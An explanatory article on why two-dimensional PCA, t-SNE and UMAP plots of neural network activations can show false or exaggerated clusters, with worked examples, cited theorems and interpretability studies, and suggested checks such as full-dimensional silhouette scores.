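# False Clusters in Two-Dimensional Pictures of Neural Network Activations, and How Many Views It Takes to Believe One

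## Activations, projections and what counts as a cluster

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that serves as input to the next. To study what a trained network has learned, researchers often record these lists for many inputs, reduce each list to two numbers and draw a scatterplot. The points often fall into groups. A group may reflect a real division inside the network, such as one between French and English text, and researchers have used scatterplots to support many claims of this kind. But the reduction to two numbers can create groups on its own, and so can the choice of inputs. An *apparent cluster* is a group of points that looks separate in a plot and has not yet been checked.

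### From inputs to a table of numbers

An *activation* is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a network computes at one layer for one input. Papers also call it a hidden state or a latent state. Researchers usually look at activations because each one is an alternative, learned representation of the input, as Rauber, Fadel and colleagues explained in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016). They studied image classifiers. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute one activation per token at every layer.

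Suppose a researcher runs 500 prompts through a language model and records the activation of each prompt's last token at one layer of width 4,096. The result is a table in which each row is a point, with *n* = 500 points and *d* = 4,096 coordinates per point. Nobody can look at a 4,096-dimensional space directly, so researchers plot the points in two dimensions. A scatterplot shows all the points at once and can bring out a grouping that nobody had thought to test for.

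Papers differ in what a row represents. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, kept a row for every token. Their models are stacks of blocks, each with an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. They recorded six vectors per token in each block, and ran the language model LLaMa-7B on 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, averaged the activations of the model Mistral-7B over each of 3,914 chunks of text, so each row represents a chunk. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, averaged the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 across 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion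 words, so each point in their plots represents a concept.

The plotted vectors may also come from a different network than the one being studied. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, plot vectors from a separate text-embedding model, so groups in their scatterplots are at best indirect evidence about Mistral-7B.

### PCA

A *projection* is any map from *d* coordinates to the two or three that a plot can show. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest in common use. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The usual plot shows the points' positions along the first two directions.

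Suppose we use PCA to reduce four points from two coordinates to one. The points are A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2), C = (−1, −2) and D = (−2, −1), and their average is (0, 0). The variance along both the horizontal and vertical axes is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Along the rising diagonal it is 4.5, more than in any other direction, and along the falling diagonal it is only 0.5. PCA therefore takes the rising diagonal as its first component, which holds 4.5 of the total 5.0, or 90% of the variance. A point (x, y) lands at (x + y)/√2 on that line. A and B both land at 2.12, and C and D both land at −2.12, so the projection loses the distance of 1.41 between A and B.

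PCA is linear, meaning that each plotted coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the original ones. It can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so a gap in a PCA plot is also a gap in the data, at least within the plane that PCA picked. The plot omits the other dimensions, and the plane often holds less than half of the variance. In the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, the first component accounts for 26% and the second for 15%, which leaves 59% outside the plot. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on vectors for several hundred characters that a language model can play, such as a jester or an editor. Depending on the model, it took 4 to 19 components to reach 70% of the variance among those vectors. On the model's replies in ordinary chats, those components explained only 19.4% to 33.6%.

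Large variance does not guarantee importance, either. Ning and colleagues found that the first token of a passage has a much longer activation vector than the other tokens, and they usually left it out because a few such vectors can hide all other structure. A few coordinates with extreme values can have a similar effect.

### t-SNE and UMAP

The two popular alternatives, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), work on neighborhoods. For each point, t-SNE finds the points close to it in the full space. It then moves the points on the page in many small steps until closeness on the page matches closeness in the data as well as it can. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors, then arranges the points in the plane by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart.

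The axes have no meaning in either method, and both give little weight to preserving long distances. Both have a setting for neighborhood size, called perplexity in t-SNE. Both also involve chance, so two runs on the same table can give different pictures.

PCA is still more common across the sciences than t-SNE or UMAP. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a survey of published work, found PCA used much more often than either. The survey also found that researchers use the plots both to look for patterns and to confirm them, in ways that may lead to false conclusions.

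Interpretability papers use PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, sometimes side by side. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) gave two language models the same logic and arithmetic problems in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and plotted the last token's activation at every layer. With all three methods, the points group by language in the early and late layers and mix in the middle ones.

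They also ran a check that needs no picture, using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For one set of logic problems in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average similarity between the English and Chinese versions of a question starts at 0.58 in the first layer, reaches 0.85 in the thirteenth and ends at 0.36 in the last. The similarity between different questions in the same language falls and then rises. These numbers come from the full vectors, so the mixing in the middle layers is unlikely to be an artifact of projection.

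*SCALEX* (2025), a method for exploring image generators, uses t-SNE to plot a generator's internal vectors and suggests that distances between clusters can show which concepts the model represents similarly. t-SNE preserves these distances least reliably, so if they were measured in the plot, the claim needs to be checked against distances between the original vectors.

### Clusters as a matter of distance

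A workable definition of a cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the points of any other group. The *silhouette score* turns this into a number. For one point, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and it runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the point sits well inside its group, a value near 0 puts it on the border, and a negative value means that another group is closer. The score of a whole grouping is the average over its points.

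Suppose the same four points are grouped as A with B and C with D. A is 1.41 from B, 4.24 from C and 4.47 from D, so *a* = 1.41, *b* = (4.24 + 4.47)/2 = 4.36, and s = (4.36 − 1.41)/4.36 = 0.68. By symmetry the other points score the same. Pairing A with C and B with D instead gives −0.31, which correctly marks a bad grouping. On the PCA line, A and B coincide, so for the first grouping *a* is 0, *b* is 4.24, and the score rises to 1, the maximum, even though the data have not changed. A silhouette score computed from the picture therefore describes only the picture, and a claim about activations needs the score from all *d* coordinates.

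By a common rule of thumb, an average score above 0.7 is strong, above 0.5 is reasonable and above 0.25 is weak. Distances tend to become alike in high dimensions, so even real groups often fall short of these values. The score also tends to be higher for compact, rounded groups and can be misleading for a ring or a long curve.

The clustering algorithm k-means divides data into as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if there are no gaps between them. Sofroniew and colleagues asked for ten groups of emotion vectors and got sensible ones, with sadness next to grief and anger next to hostility. They used UMAP only to draw the result. This is safer than finding the groups in the drawing, but it doesn't show whether the boundaries between the ten groups are sharp.

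### False and missing neighbors

A projection can introduce two kinds of error. A *false neighbor* is a point that lies close to another in the picture but not in the data, and a *missing neighbor* is one that lies close in the data but not in the picture. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) calls missing neighbors "tears". They can split one cluster into pieces. False neighbors can merge groups, and two distinct clusters may even appear in the same spot.

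Ning and colleagues found a clear case of the latter error. Some of their UMAP plots of LLaMa-7B had a few points far from everything else, which they traced back to the text. One was the full stop at the end of a recipe heading for Russian pancakes, as processed by the MLP of block 20. Most of the others they traced were vertical bars in a different passage, as processed by the attention component of block 19. The full stop and the vertical bar they compared it with had a cosine similarity of about 0.08, which is close to a right angle, while the vertical bars had a similarity of around 0.9 with one another. Yet the full stop and that vertical bar practically overlapped in the plot, so a reader would have taken all these points for one tight group.

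### What fixes a view

A *view* is one picture of the data, fixed by the choice of inputs, preprocessing, method, settings and random seed. The list gets long in practice. These are the choices behind the UMAP plots of LLaMa-7B by Ning and colleagues:

| Choice | What they chose |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 64 passages from books written before 1919 |
| Layers | Blocks 6 to 27, out of 0 to 31 |
| Place in the block | Outputs of the attention component and the MLP |
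| Tokens | All except the first of each passage |
| Preprocessing | PCA from 4,096 coordinates down to 512 |
| Distance | Cosine, which ignores the length of a vector |
| Points | 100,000 random vectors to fit the map, another 500,000 to draw |
| Settings | Trial and error |
| Random seed | Several runs |

Other papers involve further choices, such as whether to subtract the average first or which pair of components to show. The main pattern in these plots, a separation between attention outputs and MLP outputs, appeared in every run, but the stray points appeared only in some. Fitting the map on 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 nearly always produced extreme stray points, which squeezed everything else into a small area of the plot.

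Changing the layer by one can matter as much as changing the method. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activation at one of ten marked tokens, asked the model to name the altered position, and ran PCA on the activations at the end of the prompt. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the points form distinct groups by altered position at layer 17, but at layer 16 the groups largely overlap. Two results that don't rely on the plot support these groups. Clusters that k-means found in the activations matched the altered positions far more often than the 10% expected by chance, and redirecting a component at layer 17 toward a different position tended to change the model's answer.

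### Three ways an apparent cluster can mislead

A *projection artifact* is a pattern that the projection creates and the original data lack. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) give a minimal example in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, using 2,000 points scattered at random on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduces the sheet perfectly, but t-SNE at a perplexity of 30 produces false patterns. Two standard quality scores are nearly the same for both pictures. One compares all pairwise distances and the other penalizes false neighbors, but neither measures the empty space that makes viewers see groups. Ros and colleagues propose to measure that space by dividing the picture into triangles with the points as corners, then comparing each triangle's share of the total area with its share in the original data. They note that some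 distortion is unavoidable unless the original data lie on a two-dimensional surface.

A *subspace cluster* is separate from other points along some directions of the space but not in distances over all *d* coordinates. For example, two equally large groups of prompts might have activations that differ in only one of 4,096 coordinates, where their averages are 6 units apart. Within each group, every coordinate is independent and normally distributed with variance 1. On the coordinate that differs, the groups are well separated, with a silhouette score of about 0.8. PCA would tend to pick out this coordinate because its overall variance is ten times that of any other. Over all coordinates, the typical distance is √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5 within a group and √(2 × 4,096 + 36) ≈ 90.7 between groups, so the silhouette score drops to about 0.002.

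When activations split into two groups along a single direction, the grouping is real, and the network may well use that direction. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the network treats the two groups differently in every respect. A method that relies on overall distance, such as UMAP, may also miss the grouping. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) used UMAP to plot the hidden states of tokens that share a feature, meaning a property that an analysis tool had extracted from the model. Some features gave clear clusters, while others gave scattered points that were similar only within certain subspaces. Disagreement between a PCA plot and a UMAP plot is therefore weak evidence that a grouping is false.

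An *input-driven cluster* is present in the activations, often in all *d* coordinates, but it has the wrong label because of how the researcher collected the inputs. If a study's English prompts were all about arithmetic and its Hindi prompts all about geography, a gap between "languages" could just as well be a gap between topics, and no change of projection would reveal the mistake. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same questions in every language. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 story topics for every emotion, and still found that things unrelated to emotion could influence their vectors. They removed the main directions of variation measured on emotionally neutral text, but they think some confounds from the data set probably remain.

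The wrong name can also credit the network with structure that was already in the inputs. Rauber and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the last hidden layer of an untrained network for 2,000 images of handwritten digits. The images already formed groups by digit, and on average 83.78% of a point's six nearest neighbors in the plot showed the same digit. For the raw pixels, the figure was 89.12%. Images of the same digit resemble one another before any network processes them, and the random weights preserved most of that resemblance. Training made the groups much clearer, so the trained network's plot did show something it had learned, but judging how much requires comparing it with the untrained network's plot.

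## t-SNE: clear clusters from points that are almost equally far apart

Random noise can look clustered in a t-SNE plot. In the 2016 Distill article *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson plotted 500 random points from a 100-dimensional normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. This data has no groups, but at a perplexity of 2 the plot shows dense clumps with gaps between them. A researcher who adjusts the perplexity until some structure appears might well stop there. At a perplexity of 30, the clumps disappear and the points cover the page almost evenly.

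The even spread is more accurate because, as Distill explains, high-dimensional normal data lies close to the surface of a sphere, with roughly equal spaces between the points. Two of these 500 points are typically about 14.1 units apart, with a standard deviation of about 1, and even a point's nearest neighbor is usually about 11.5 units away. At low perplexity, t-SNE exaggerates these small differences in distance.

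### From distances to a picture

For each point *i*, t-SNE divides a total share of 1 among all the other points, giving more to closer ones. The share of point *j* is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where d_ij is the distance between *i* and *j* in the original data, the sum runs over every point *k* other than *i*, and σ_i is a width that belongs to point *i*. A small width gives nearly everything to the nearest neighbor. A large one makes the shares almost equal.

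Suppose a point has three neighbors at squared distances 1, 1 and 4, and 2σ² = 1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.018, which add up to 0.754. Dividing by that total gives shares of about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

The user sets the widths indirectly, through the perplexity. The perplexity of a set of shares is e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p is their entropy. It measures the effective number of neighbors, so equal shares for k neighbors give a perplexity of exactly k. In the example it is 2.2, which counts the two close neighbors and a little of the third. Raising 2σ² to 10 changes the shares to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27 and the perplexity to 2.97, just under the maximum of 3. t-SNE searches for a separate width for each point that gives the perplexity the user chose. Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50.

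The algorithm then averages the shares in both directions to get one *input affinity* per pair, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. Distances on the page also become affinities, by a different formula:

q_ij = (1 + r_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + r_kl²)⁻¹

Here r_ij is the distance between the two points on the page, and the sum covers all pairs. The aim is to make the page affinities match the input affinities, which t-SNE does by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions:

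KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

A pair with a high input affinity adds a lot to this sum if its points land far apart.

The points usually start at random positions and move in small steps. Two points move together when their input affinity is higher than their page affinity, and apart when it is lower. For the first few hundred steps, a stage called early exaggeration, implementations multiply the input affinities by a constant, commonly 12, which draws groups together. The process ends near a *stationary* picture, where the forces on every point cancel. The same data can have many stationary pictures, so two runs can differ.

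These formulas account for the clumps in the noise. To reach a perplexity of 2, t-SNE has to make each width so small that about two neighbors get most of the share. If 2σ² is 5, a neighbor at distance 11.5 gets more than ten times the share of one at distance 12, even though the distances differ by only 4%. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) describes the same mechanism at the common perplexity of 30. When the dimension is high enough, the widths shrink until small differences in distance have a large effect.

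### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace much of this behavior to one property of the first formula. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance changes nothing in the output. The exponential splits into two factors:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) · exp(−C / 2σ²)

The factor with C is the same for all neighbors of a point, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. This holds for any width, so the perplexity search finds the same width as before. The input affinities therefore stay the same, and so do the stationary pictures, because t-SNE uses the data only through those affinities. Lee and Verleysen studied this property in 2011.

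Adding 100 to the squared distances in the example makes them 101, 101 and 104. The shares are still 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, but the far neighbor, which was twice as far away as the near ones, is now only √(104/101) ≈ 1.015 times as far. The four points A, B, C and D of the previous section, grouped as A with B and C with D, had a silhouette score of 0.68. Adding 100 to each of their squared distances lowers the score to 0.07 but doesn't change the t-SNE pictures.

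Points with these new distances always exist, given enough dimensions. We can construct them by giving each point an extra coordinate of its own, equal to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance. Independent noise with variance v in each of d coordinates has nearly the same effect, adding about 2dv to every squared distance. The squared distances between high-dimensional measurements therefore often include a large constant already.

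### Impostor data

Bergam and colleagues use the invariance to build an "impostor", a data set with the same t-SNE pictures as the original but much weaker clusters. They shrink all squared distances by the same factor so that the largest equals a small number, add 1 to each, and recover points from the resulting table of distances. If the small number is 0.01, all squared distances end up between 1 and 1.01, so the distances themselves differ by at most half a percent.

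Their Theorem 3 generalizes this. For any data set, any division of it into groups of at least two points, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another data set whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's and which has exactly the same stationary t-SNE pictures at every perplexity. A corollary shows that, for two groups of equal size, a single picture with a perfect score of 1 is the best possible t-SNE picture for a family of data sets whose own scores take every value between 0 and 1. The same results hold for two other common measures of cluster strength, the Calinski–Harabasz and Dunn indices.

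They tried the recipe on data from single-cell genomics, a field where researchers disagree about how far to trust such maps. The original data set has 2,638 cells with 50 numbers each. Its t-SNE plot and the impostor's are hard to tell apart. But a heat map of the distances between all pairs of cells shows that the impostor's clusters are far less separated, and the silhouette scores of the two data sets also clearly differ.

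The theorem covers every perplexity and every stationary picture, so if researchers can't judge how strong a cluster is from one t-SNE plot, they can't judge it from a hundred plots with different seeds and settings. They can learn more about the cluster's strength from a single silhouette score computed from the original distances.

Adding a constant to make an impostor doesn't change the order of the distances, so every point keeps its nearest neighbors, and members of a group are still slightly closer to one another than to outsiders. The groups in an impostor are therefore real rather than noise, but t-SNE makes them look far more separate than they are.

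Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, which weakens the invariance. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two normal distributions in 100 dimensions. After PCA, the pictures no longer matched exactly, but they still found data sets with similar pictures and very different silhouette scores. PCA probably gives this partial protection because the added constant comes from nearly as many directions as there are points, and PCA discards most of them. UMAP does not have the exact invariance either. It placed the clusters of the single-cell impostor in new positions, but the overall plot looked much like that of the original.

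### Almost the same data, different pictures

Nearly identical data sets can also produce different t-SNE pictures. By Theorem 5, for any ε > 0 and any two pictures that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two data sets that have these pictures as stationary outputs and whose matching squared distances are within a factor of 1 ± ε of each other. The proof starts with a data set that produces each picture and applies the impostor recipe to both. Adding a large enough constant to all the squared distances makes both data sets almost equidistant, and therefore almost identical.

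Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all exactly 1 unit apart. They systematically changed the distances by tiny amounts (ε = 0.01) and got a series of very different t-SNE plots. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data.

Li and Mossel proved that if four or more points are all exactly the same distance apart, every picture with the lowest possible KL divergence puts them in one spot. The input affinities are then all equal, and the page affinities can match them only if all pairs are equally far apart on the page too. In a plane, that is impossible for more than three points unless they coincide. A single dot is a sensible picture of equal distances, but almost any picture becomes possible once the distances differ very slightly.

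A real data set is unlikely to contain the carefully designed changes in these examples. But distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar, and t-SNE then relies on differences that are small compared with the distances. A researcher can't use the theorem to determine whether those differences are signal or noise.

### One added point

Adding a single point can erase two real clusters from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from a mixture of two normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and the t-SNE plot showed both groups clearly. When they added one point at the average of the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed.

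In high dimensions, points from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of *d* coordinates are about √(2d) apart, but only about √d from their average. A point added at the average therefore becomes the nearest neighbor of almost every other point. For each point, t-SNE divides a fixed total of similarity among its neighbors. The added point receives a large part of that total, which leaves less for neighbors in the same group and weakens the forces that held the groups together.

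Theorem 7 describes the extreme case, a perplexity of 1, where each point gives its entire share to its nearest neighbor. Of the theorem's two data sets, one consists of equidistant points and has a silhouette score of 0 however one divides it. The other has two clear groups, with squared distances of 1 inside a group and 3 between groups, and scores 0.42. Once a point is added at the average of each data set, the two have exactly the same t-SNE pictures. In the clustered data, the added point is barely the nearest neighbor of every other point, because its squared distance to each is 1 − 1/(2n), slightly less than the 1 between points in the same group.

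A perplexity of 1 is unrealistic, and a higher perplexity reduces the share that goes to the added point. But the damage persisted at typical settings and in data sets of 1,000 and 5,000 points. One added point affected UMAP less, although several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

A single point has little influence on a t-SNE picture unless it is badly placed. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) deleted single points from simulated and real data and measured how much the rest of the picture moved. With 5,000 points, the change was about 3% to 4% of the size of the layout, by a measure that compares all positions before and after. However, a researcher who adds the average activation to a t-SNE plot as a reference mark may be adding a point that distorts the picture.

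The attack also works on vectors from a language model. Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC News articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from RoBERTa. This time they needed more than one added point. They ran k-means on the vectors and built each new point by averaging one of the cluster centers with ten randomly chosen articles. Adding 220 such points, about 10% of the data, halved the articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot, measured against their true topics.

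Adding 1,100 points far outside the data, by contrast, did not degrade the topic clusters. t-SNE also hides how extreme such outliers are. It assigns each point weights on its neighbors that sum to 1, no matter how far away they are, so even a remote point has a minimum pull toward the rest. By Theorem 9, the gap between an outlier and the other points in a stationary picture can't exceed about 3.27 times the diameter of those other points (or 3.27 units, if the diameter is below 1), plus a term that vanishes as the data set grows. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of financial data with 50 fraud cases among 5,050 points, t-SNE mixed the fraud cases in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP often puts outliers deep inside clusters, so an apparent cluster may contain points that are far from it in the original data.

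### Why a flat picture must misplace some neighbors

The added point is hard to draw correctly because it is a neighbor of every other point. Suppose a picture should place neighbors less than 1 unit apart and all other pairs at least 1 unit apart. If a point has hundreds of neighbors that are not neighbors of one another, the picture must place them all less than 1 unit from that point but at least 1 unit from each other, and a plane has room for only five such neighbors.

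In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, the same team (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) study this problem more generally. They represent a data set as a graph, with a line between every two points that count as neighbors, and ask how many dimensions a picture needs to keep neighbors close and other pairs apart. For almost all graphs, this number grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of points, even if the picture allows some overlap between the distances of neighbors and non-neighbors. Under the strict rule above, it is at least about n/15 for n points in ordinary Euclidean space, or 33 dimensions for 500 points. These limits apply to every projection method.

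"Almost all graphs" is an average over every possible pattern of neighbors, and real data is more orderly. The bounds are milder when every point has the same small number of neighbors, but the required dimension still grows as points are added. Even in random graphs with clear clusters, where there are more links inside groups than between them, the required dimension typically grows with the logarithm of *n*, unless all members of a group are neighbors of one another and the picture is allowed to be inexact.

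Snoeck and colleagues point out that a picture can misplace neighbors without misplacing clusters. Li and Mossel, for example, took 1,000 random points on a sphere in 20 dimensions and left out a wide band around the middle, leaving two opposite caps. t-SNE correctly drew the caps as two separate clusters, but the arrangement of the points within each cluster showed hardly any of their original structure.

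### When t-SNE is right about clusters

Before these negative results, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that t-SNE reveals all clusters, with high probability, if the data meets two main conditions. Squared distances within a cluster must be close to a single typical value, and squared distances between clusters must be larger than this value by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The proof guarantees that any two members of a cluster are at most half as far apart in the picture as either is from any point outside the cluster.

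Even weak clusters can meet the conditions. For normally distributed groups with variance 1 in each of *d* coordinates, the centers need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 4,096 coordinates, this is 8 units, while each group has a radius of about 64. At that separation, two groups would have a silhouette score of about 0.004 in the full space. A random projection, one of the standard linear methods, needs the centers to be separated by a distance on the order of the radius.

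The results for and against t-SNE reflect much the same behavior. t-SNE can find real groups whose distances barely differ from the background, and it draws them as if they were far apart. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance behind exaggerated clusters may also help by filtering out high-dimensional noise. They plotted samples from two normal distributions in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the dimension rose, but the t-SNE plots still showed the two real groups.

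Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that if the data is clustered, each cluster contracts exponentially fast in the plot during the early exaggeration stage. Two clusters could land on the same spot, but this is extremely unlikely from a random start. They also showed that, with suitable settings, this stage behaves like spectral clustering, an older method that groups points using the eigenvectors of a table of similarities. They therefore warn against treating agreement between the two methods as support from two independent views, since both may be doing nearly the same calculation.

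The proofs behind these guarantees mostly rely on an exaggeration factor that grows in proportion to the number of points, instead of the usual 12. Arora and colleagues' result also concerns the picture at the end of early exaggeration, which differed significantly from the final picture in Li and Mossel's experiments. More importantly, the proofs show that clustered data will produce clusters in the plot, but a researcher with a plot needs to infer from its clusters that the data are clustered.

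t-SNE can also miss clusters altogether. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found data sets with clear groups that t-SNE failed to separate, even after they tried other settings and other optimization methods. In some cases a better KL divergence came with a worse picture of the clusters. A t-SNE plot without groups is therefore not good evidence that the activations have none.

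### Exaggerated clusters and invented ones

Liu and colleagues found that t-SNE can exaggerate a cluster, making a real group look stronger than it is, or invent one that corresponds to no real group, like a clump in the Distill noise. They also found that both errors involve sudden jumps, where two almost identical inputs can land in different parts of the picture.

They saw the first kind in features that the image classifier ResNet-18 had computed for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. The classifier gave some ambiguous images substantial probability of belonging to more than one class, but t-SNE still placed many of them inside well-separated clusters. The groups were real, but the empty space between them made the classifier look far more certain than it was.

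False clusters are easiest to recognize in data with a known shape. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) ran t-SNE on 2,000 points along a straight line, at a perplexity of 5. t-SNE broke the line into many separate pieces, and the locations of the breaks depended on the starting positions. They also ran it on a square grid of 400 evenly spaced points, at a perplexity of 4. In two of nine runs from random starts, the grid split into two well-separated parts, and all nine runs had smaller breaks.

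Choosing the run with the lowest KL divergence would not have solved the problem. For the line, t-SNE minimized a version of the KL divergence that leaves out a constant, and lower values are better. A random start reached −5.482, lower than the −5.476 reached by starting from the PCA plot, even though the PCA start preserved the line better. An intact straight line scored only −1.123, though this comparison puts it at a slight disadvantage because it was not rescaled to suit t-SNE.

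Making more t-SNE plots can expose some false clusters. A split that appears in only two of nine runs is suspect. The noise clumps are harder to catch by rerunning, because each point has the same nearest neighbors in every run, and the same points may well clump together again. Changing the perplexity works better, as the Distill example shows. Liu and colleagues score each point to detect small false fragments, and recommend raising the perplexity at least until the number of high-scoring points levels off. Changing the seed or perplexity won't correct how separated an exaggerated cluster looks, so its separation has to be measured in the original activations.

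## Colon cancer data: any picture can be found when dimensions outnumber points

Unlike t-SNE, a linear projection such as PCA can't create a gap that isn't in the data. But when a data set has more coordinates than points, any division of the points into two groups appears as a gap along some direction, so a researcher or program that searches for a split will find one.

Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, showed this with measurements of gene activity from a study of colon cancer. The data cover 2,000 genes in each of 62 tissue samples, 22 normal and 40 from tumors. They made up a scatterplot of 62 points in which the normal and tumor samples formed two separate groups, then computed a projection of the real data that reproduced it. The same calculation would have worked for any of the roughly 34 quadrillion ways to divide the samples into groups of 22 and 40, so the separation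 in the plot is not evidence of a difference between normal and tumor tissue. They also reproduced an arbitrary arrangement of 400 points with 400 photographs of faces, each made of 10,304 pixels.

### What the theorem allows

The theorem applies to any *n* points with at least *n* − 1 coordinates, provided they are in general position, which roughly means that no point is redundant. Continuous measurements meet this condition with probability 1. Exact duplicates break it, since no projection can separate two identical activations. When the condition holds, for any arrangement of *n* points in the plane that don't all lie on one line, some projection of the data is "similar" to that arrangement.

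The appendix defines "similar" exactly. Let X be the data, with one row per point, and let Y be the target arrangement, with two columns. Then there is a matrix Q, whose two columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, such that

XQ = YA + 1bᵀ

where A is an invertible 2 × 2 matrix and the last term shifts every point by the same amount b. The projection can therefore be a shifted, rotated, mirrored, stretched or slanted copy of the target. A circle may come out as an ellipse. But straight lines stay straight, and an empty strip between two groups stays empty. Measured across the strip, its width relative to the groups doesn't change either.

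With very few points, this definition is too loose to be interesting. Any triangle is similar to any other, and a square is similar to two tight pairs of points, because squashing it in one direction brings its corners together in pairs. With 62 points, the target has 124 coordinates, while A and b contain only six numbers, so the match comes almost entirely from the choice of projection.

### Four points in three dimensions

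The corners of a regular tetrahedron show how one data set can contain contradictory groupings:

| Point | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| R | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| S | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every two points are 2.83 apart, so the points have no clusters, and any division into two pairs has a silhouette score of 0. Along the first coordinate, however, P and Q coincide at 1, and R and S coincide at −1. The second coordinate groups P with R, and the third groups P with S. These are the only three ways to divide four points into pairs, and each has the maximum silhouette score of 1 along its own coordinate. Along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 1), P is an outlier and the other three points coincide.

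In general, putting *n* points at chosen horizontal positions means solving *n* equations in *d* + 1 unknowns, one weight for each of the *d* coordinates plus a constant. The equations have a solution if *d* is at least *n* − 1. The vertical positions need a second set of weights. An orthogonal projection requires the two sets to be perpendicular and equal in length, which they may not be. Replacing them with two that are, in the same plane, only stretches and slants the picture, which the matrix A allows.

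Pires and Branco prove this differently, by first standardizing the data so that it has variance 1 in every direction it occupies, which machine learning researchers call whitening. If *d* is at least *n* − 1, every data set becomes the same shape, with all points √(2(*n* − 1)) apart. Three points form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Every standardized target picture is a projection of this shape, and undoing the standardization gives a projection of the original data. Whitening 500 activations of 4,096 coordinates, using only those activations to estimate the variances, therefore puts every pair 31.6 apart regardless of the prompts, so their distances no longer carry any information.

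### Fewer genes than samples

The theorem needs 61 genes for 62 samples. Pires and Branco also took random selections of 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 genes and searched each for the projection closest to the same two-group target. None could match the target perfectly, but the two groups were still noticeable even with 10 genes. They conclude that patterns in a projection can be dangerous to interpret unless there are many more points than coordinates.

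Tumors and normal tissue may really differ in those 10 genes, though, and the plots include no comparison with shuffled labels. A short calculation gives an idea of what such a comparison would show. If the labels are random, the best-fitting direction accounts on average for a fraction *d*/(*n* − 1) of their variance. For groups of 22 and 40, that translates into roughly these gaps between the group averages:

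| Genes | Share of label variance fitted by chance | Gap, in standard deviations within a group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 49% | 2.1 |
| 40 | 66% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 82% | 4.5 |
| 60 | 98% | 16 |

Meaningless labels would produce two clearly separate groups with 50 genes but heavily overlapping groups with 10, so some of the separation that Pires and Branco saw with 10 genes may well be real.

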